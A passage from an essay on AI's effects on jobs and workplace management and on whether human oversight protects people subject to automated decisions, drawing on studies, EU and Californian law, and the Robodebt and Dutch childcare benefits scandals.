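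- Interest rates rose in 2022, but allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the estimate at about 18 points.
- Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted education. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates, or that AI hurts them because it knows what they learnt at university.
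- Remote work makes it harder to train beginners. Allowing for it leaves about 15 points, and exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as receptionist and bank teller, also did worse.

Supporters of the remote-work explanation doubt that AI is to blame for young graduates' trouble finding work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who thinks junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work.

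The sample is also a problem. It includes few very small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the payroll data, but a national survey found a gap of only 2 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they expected any effect of AI to show. They used a monthly government survey and compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate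 but didn't change the result. They did find some link between graduates' unemployment and jobs that people can do remotely.

Both findings can be true. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes a café job instead leaves the exposed occupations without becoming unemployed. She still has less choice than she expected when she enrolled, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure. The survey is also small enough to miss a moderate rise in unemployment.

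It is also unclear which young people are losing out. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that young workers without degrees bore the decline in AI-exposed jobs, while graduates' hourly earnings rose by about 2.6%. Freelancers have the least protection when an employer changes tools, and AI affected their work early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which writers' monthly earnings on a single online platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and another in which demand for machine-learning programmers grew by 24%.

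### What workers want agents to do

The studies in customer support and Kenya tested assistants, and the employment data don't separate assistants from agents that work alone. We have much less evidence about how autonomous agents affect the people whose work they take over. We know more about what workers want agents to do.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks they did themselves, 844 in all. They also asked 52 AI experts what agents could do. Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which rates tasks by how much human involvement they need. The examples in the last column are not from the study.

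| Level | What the AI agent needs | Example from an insurer's call centre |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Nothing; it handles the task alone | Resetting a password |
| H2 | A little human input to do its best | Sorting complaints |
| H3 | An equal partner; the two do better together than apart | Working out a disputed claim |
| H4 | Human input to succeed at all | Deciding whether to bend a rule for a widow |
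| H5 | Continuous human involvement | Calming someone whose house has flooded |

Feng and colleagues' levels describe how a developer has built an agent, whereas Shao and colleagues' levels describe the task. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level isn't automatically better.

Workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks, even after considering whether they might lose their jobs to it, but for only 17% of those in arts, design and media. Their most common reason for welcoming it was to free up time for more valuable work. For nearly half of all tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with agents in 47, but the experts thought agents could already do most tasks alone in 16, including computer programming, proofreading and travel booking.

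To see what developers were building, Shao and colleagues matched the tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. The start-ups were spread fairly evenly between tasks that workers wanted automated and tasks they didn't, with 41% of the matches in the second group. Investors seem to have been indifferent to workers' wishes, which is unsurprising because the employer is usually the customer. The 41% figure is approximate because an AI model did the matching from short company descriptions.

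The experts gave their ratings in early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Agents can probably now do some of the tasks that workers wanted to keep and that agents couldn't do at the time. Workers who want to free up time for better work are also assuming that they will keep that time. If an agent saves the tenant two hours a night, the company might give her the interesting claims, or it might send her home early without pay for those hours.

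### When software is the manager

The scale measures human involvement, which isn't the same as agency. If it covered physical work, a warehouse picker who walks wherever her headset sends her would rate H5 because the work can't be done without her, even though she decides almost nothing. Researchers use the term algorithmic management for software that takes over a manager's tasks, such as assigning jobs and scheduling, timing and scoring workers.

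Algorithmic management tools are already common. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers, but no workers, in six countries. About 90% of the managers in the United States said their firms used at least one tool. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried that it was unclear who was accountable, or that they couldn't follow the software's logic.

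Some workers prefer to get their tasks from software. In experiments at a warehouse run by the Chinese company Alibaba, Bing Bai and colleagues (2022) gave workers their picking orders through either a machine or a person. Those assigned orders by the machine thought the process fairer and worked faster. Software may remove one kind of arbitrary power, a supervisor's ability to give the easy orders to friends. But whoever sets the software's targets can raise them at will for everybody at once, which is domination in Pettit's sense as much as a supervisor's favouritism is.

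The evidence of harm is clearer for scheduling. Many shops use software to predict how busy they will be, and call staff in or send them home to match. Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett (2019) surveyed about 28,000 American workers in retail and food service, and found that unstable hours were more strongly associated with distress and bad sleep than low pay was. The survey can't prove that the schedules caused these problems, or that software caused the unstable schedules, since managers without it also change shifts at short notice.

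A trial at the clothing chain Gap suggests that the problem lies in what employers use the software for. Some shops gave staff steadier hours and an app for swapping shifts among themselves, while others changed little. Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues (2022) report that productivity in the first group rose by about 5%, because sales rose by about 3% and the shops used slightly less labour. The app, a small piece of automation, moved a decision from managers to workers. It would let the tenant swap a shift to meet her landlord without asking anyone's permission. Laws on automated dismissal, where they exist, help her less here, because a target or a schedule can make a job unbearable without the software dismissing anyone.

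### Building AI for workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One uses a camera and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person exactly what to unscrew. The person only needs to be able to use basic tools and follow directions. Another works with a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs and readings. It recommends tests, fills in the paperwork and makes up practice cases for her to learn from. A human does the physical work with either tool, but the first is a form of algorithmic management. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to influence which kind of tool companies build.

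They distinguish five kinds of technological change: those that make workers better at their present tasks, make machines better at theirs, move tasks from workers to machines, let less expert people do expert work, or create tasks that require new expertise. They consider only the last unambiguously good for workers. Even a tool that makes workers better at their present tasks can eliminate jobs. If each call-center worker can answer twice as many calls and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs half as many workers.

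Acemoglu and colleagues think companies build too little pro-worker AI because they expect to earn more from automation, and because AI researchers treat machines that exceed all human abilities as the highest goal. They propose nine policies, including public investment in tools for health care and education, changes to the tax code, more competition, a say for workers, and measures against "expertise theft". Those measures would matter to the experienced support workers whose skill the assistant passed on to everyone else. Taxes can change whether a company chooses a worker or a machine. If a worker costs £100 plus £25 in tax and a machine costs £110 plus £5, the company saves £10 by buying the machine, even though the machine costs more before tax.

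They also argue that AI is better suited to collaborating with people than to replacing them. An automated surgeon must almost never fail, whereas a stethoscope only has to help a doctor do better than she would without it. This argument is persuasive while AI makes frequent mistakes, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. A lasting case for pro-worker AI therefore has to depend on what people should be able to do and earn.

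The paper annoyed the economist Joshua Gans. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he shares the wish for more equal outcomes but writes that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is and isn't sure anyone does. A related objection is that nobody can tell in advance which tools will complement labour. The example of Autor and Thompson's clerks seems to support this, since the same computers made one kind of clerk scarcer and better paid and the other more numerous and lower paid. The definition also leaves unclear which of these changes was pro-worker.

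The same research partly answers the objection, though. Autor and Thompson could predict much of the later change in pay from how much expertise each job's routine tasks required in 1977. An official in 1977 with the right theory might therefore have predicted these changes fairly well, if she had also known that computers would take over routine tasks and little else. It is harder today to predict which tasks AI will not take over. New tasks are even harder to predict, and their creation is the only kind of change that Acemoglu and colleagues consider reliably good for workers.

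This counts most against policies that require officials to predict which tools will turn out best, such as grants for particular tools. Taxing workers and machines more equally doesn't require a forecast, and neither does giving workers a say in how their employer uses AI. The tenant and her colleagues can't predict what an assistant will do to their wages in ten years, but they would know within a week whether it still left them decisions to make. They would learn this after the company had installed the tool, when they might also be easier to replace, so they need a right to reopen the decision.

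## Does human oversight protect people who are subject to automated decisions?

Workers can at least argue with their employer about a new tool. People whose benefits, job applications or loans are cut off or rejected by software never chose the system and may not know it exists. Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect them through human oversight, in which a person can monitor, correct, override or stop the system. But the overseer usually works for the organisation that uses the system.

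### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. An organisation can still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

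Courts have made it harder for a company to escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on it.

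The EU AI Act instead specifies what overseers must be able to do. Under *Article 14* (European Commission, text as amended in July 2026), developers of "high-risk" systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Many systems for hiring, lending and public benefits count as high-risk. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, two competent people must separately confirm a match, with exceptions for policing and border control.

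These powers belong to the overseer, so they help a claimant only if the overseer uses them well. The claimant will also have to wait, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties from August 2026. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems on the law's list of sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the expected date of the last main stage.

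In September 2026, California passed a narrower law, Senate Bill 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under it, an employer can't let software alone decide whether to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies primarily on software, a human has to corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A manager therefore can't just approve the software's decision, as TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out.

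CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that employers who rely primarily on software must notify workers and give them access to data. This is better than requiring only human review, because workers can use the data to contest the decision. But an employer might claim that the software was only one factor among several, and the worker would have trouble proving otherwise. The law also does not protect job applicants whom software rejects. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill as overly broad.

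### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system gave them a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI. An official may face the same problem with every case if agreeing takes one click and overriding requires a written justification.

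The AI Act tries to counter automation bias by helping overseers "remain aware" of it. This seems weak, since people can know about a bias and still have it. The remedy is also hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that nobody can prove an overseer was biased without knowing what an unbiased one would have decided, and for many decisions there is no agreed answer. The paper considers expert testimony the only viable proof for now, but few rejected job applicants can afford an expert.

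Green (2021) made the general case against relying on overseers after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some policies forbid decisions by software alone, while others require officials to keep their discretion or play a meaningful part in the decision. Green argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies could make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its errors, then blame that official when the system fails. If human review comes only after the decision, the people affected have to ask for it.

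Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow the algorithm. It is sensible to put this burden on whoever wants the system. However, officials also make mistakes without software, and an agency that fails Green's test may go on making them. We therefore need to know how well people make decisions with AI advice compared with people without it.

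### Testing the overseers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It first had 528 people add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" version didn't.

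Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose which person to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of these people. Some had no AI, and the others had advice from one of the two versions. Participants earned more if the person they chose had performed well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic versions equally. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair version this bias disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men. The generic version also increased discrimination against Italians, while the fair version didn't remove the nationality bias. So people whose job was to check the advice adopted its biases, even after a warning.

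Yet the professionals didn't defer to the AI much. Even when it rated one candidate two grades above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

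Overriding good advice can do as much damage as accepting bad advice. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those but also overturns a share *w* of the correct ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e × c > (1 − e) × w*

Out of 1,000 decisions on benefits, a system that is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 mistakes. A reviewer who corrects half of them fixes 25, but if she also overturns 3% of the other 950, she creates 28 or 29 new ones. (A claimant might not mind if those errors are all in her favour.)

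The experiment used small payments and strangers on a screen, so people may take more care over real loans. But in follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted to be told when to override the AI and whether their choices had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own biases.

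Explanations of an AI system's fairness may also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which non-experts decided imaginary parole cases alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus information about whether the AI's bias was low or high. The same people took part in all three conditions, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. It is still unclear why this information worked when the Commission's warning did not.

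The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from a randomised trial involving real decisions about children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied hundreds of American social workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of the reported families, the social workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of going into foster care, but they were free to ignore it. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the social workers investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

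The scores also seem to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children with low scores, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers using the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

These social workers had several advantages over the professionals in the Commission's experiment. They met in teams of about five, discussed each family and had information that the algorithm lacked. Their notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to facts it didn't include, such as a recent change in the family. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and suffer no career penalty for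 slowing decisions down. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied consumer lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, but a clerk with a heavy caseload has little time to exercise it.

The trial also measured protection only for the children, although their parents are subject to the decision too. If the team decides not to investigate, families often never learn that someone reported them. Secrecy may be necessary when a child is at risk, but that reason doesn't justify a bank hiding how it scored a borrower.

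### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the usual example of what happens when a government removes people from decisions. From 2015, it compared the annual income that employers reported to the tax office with the income that benefit claimants had declared each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the government asked the claimant to explain. If the claimant didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be years old, the scheme could calculate a debt by dividing the annual income evenly across the year.

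Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half while earning nothing. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, she would appear to owe

*0.5 × (1,000 − 100) × 13 = A$5,850*

when she owed nothing. Previously, staff often got the missing payslips from employers, and the law still required the government to establish a debt before it collected one. Robodebt in effect made claimants disprove it. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

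An official who approved each debt would probably not have prevented this. Staff who handled cases by hand in the scheme's early phase also used averaging, which gave the wrong answer even when they followed the formula correctly. Warnings from inside government didn't stop the scheme either. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the law, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 about the unfairness she was seeing. Only her superiors could stop the errors, and the scheme continued for more than two years after she wrote.

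Less machine autonomy would, however, have greatly reduced the harm. Automation raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. At the old pace, reviewing 433,000 people would have taken about 22 years. Keeping staff in the process would have protected most claimants by making it too expensive to pursue them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the software had much less autonomy. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but got no information about why the model had scored them so high.

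Officials then made the decisions that ruined families. Under the authority's "all-or-nothing" approach, a parent who couldn't document a small part of her childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. Someone who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay all of it. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

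Giving the model less autonomy would have achieved little, since it only ranked applications and people already made the decisions. Removing the model might have spared some parents it flagged because of their nationality. But the authority also pursued whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud, and it didn't need a risk score to do that. Even a careful official who knew the reason for every score would still have worked under a rule that made parents owe thousands over a missing receipt.

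The Dutch case also shows why a ban on decisions made by software alone can fail to protect people. The system formally had the human reviewer that Article 22 is meant to ensure. Ministers, tax officials and judges could soften the rule, but the parents had very little power to make them do so.

### Powers held by the person affected

Claimants and parents could try to protect themselves in both countries, but most of the means available to them failed for years.

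| What a person needs | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Letters mentioned a mismatch in income but did not clearly explain averaging | Parents did not know that software had scored them |
| Reasons | Claimants struggled to find out how the government had calculated the debt | Officials often did not say which document was missing |
| A human hearing | Early letters left out the phone number of the team in charge | Some parents waited years for an answer to an objection |
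| Appeal | From 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the scheme continued | The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019 |
| Collective challenge | A test case led the government to give up debts based only on averaging in 2019, and a class action won compensation | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament exposed the practice and forced an inquiry |

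BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why an algorithm made it. The AI Act, in a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems the right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that this right is likely to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with rights under the GDPR.

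A case from Idaho suggests that an explanation can help people challenge an automated decision when they have lawyers and experts who can use it. The state used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 disabled adults, and many of the budgets were cut. It called the formula a trade secret and refused to reveal it until a court ordered it to. Experts working with the claimants' lawyers then found serious faults in the data and statistics, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budgets violated the claimants' right to due process. Few of the claimants could have found the faults by themselves.

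Appeals can work well for people who use them. KFF, an American health policy organisation, studied private insurers in Medicare, the public programme for older people. In 2023 the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals and won at least part of what they wanted in 81.7% of those appeals. This means insurers at least partly reversed fewer than one in ten of all their refusals. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so we can't assume that most of the other refusals were wrong. The figures also don't show which refusals involved software.

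Still, the low rate of appeals is troubling. Appealing has the same learning, compliance and psychological costs that Herd and Moynihan found in claiming benefits, and people face them just after losing money or care. A tenant who works nights may pay a false debt of £200 because contesting it would take her three mornings. A right to a human hearing would help her if she could use it by phone after work, but if it requires a written statement and a day in court, it will mostly help people with time and education.

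People affected by automated decisions seem to value being able to contest them more than having a human overseer. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about hypothetical loan decisions. Participants thought the process was fairer when applicants could contest the result, and explanations made them feel better informed, but the researchers found no evidence that adding a human overseer made a difference. The study measured only how fair the process seemed, and people could like a bank's appeals process even if almost no appeals succeeded.

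Collective challenges have the best record of changing a system. Ljungholm (2026) discusses two systems that ended in 2020 after legal challenges. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, which combined government records to flag possible benefit fraud, after civil society groups and a trade union sued. The British Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality after campaigners sued. Both outcomes also helped people who had never complained. But these are well-known victories, and we don't know how many similar challenges failed, or never started because nobody could pay for them. Ljungholm wants regulators to have the resources to audit systems themselves, because opacity can turn the right to be heard into "an empty formality".

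An institution can more easily limit the effect of individual appeals. Terry Carney, the tribunal member in the Robodebt cases, ruled against averaging several times in 2017. The department could have taken the question to a higher court by appealing his rulings, but it didn't, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at his level. So the department could lose to one claimant and keep sending the same letter to everyone else. This is close to domination in Pettit's sense, because nobody could make the department justify its treatment of people who hadn't appealed.

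AI agents could make appeals much less tiring. An agent that detected a wrong debt, found the payslips and drafted the appeal would give a claimant some of the help that Idaho's claimants got from lawyers. But if millions of people appealed, tribunals would need many more staff, and the government might use its own AI agents to contest every case.

Making institutions act on the appeals they lose would be cheaper. A law could require an agency that has lost several appeals on the same ground to either take the question to a higher court or reopen every similar decision, including those nobody contested. Under such a law, Carney's rulings could have helped people who had already paid.
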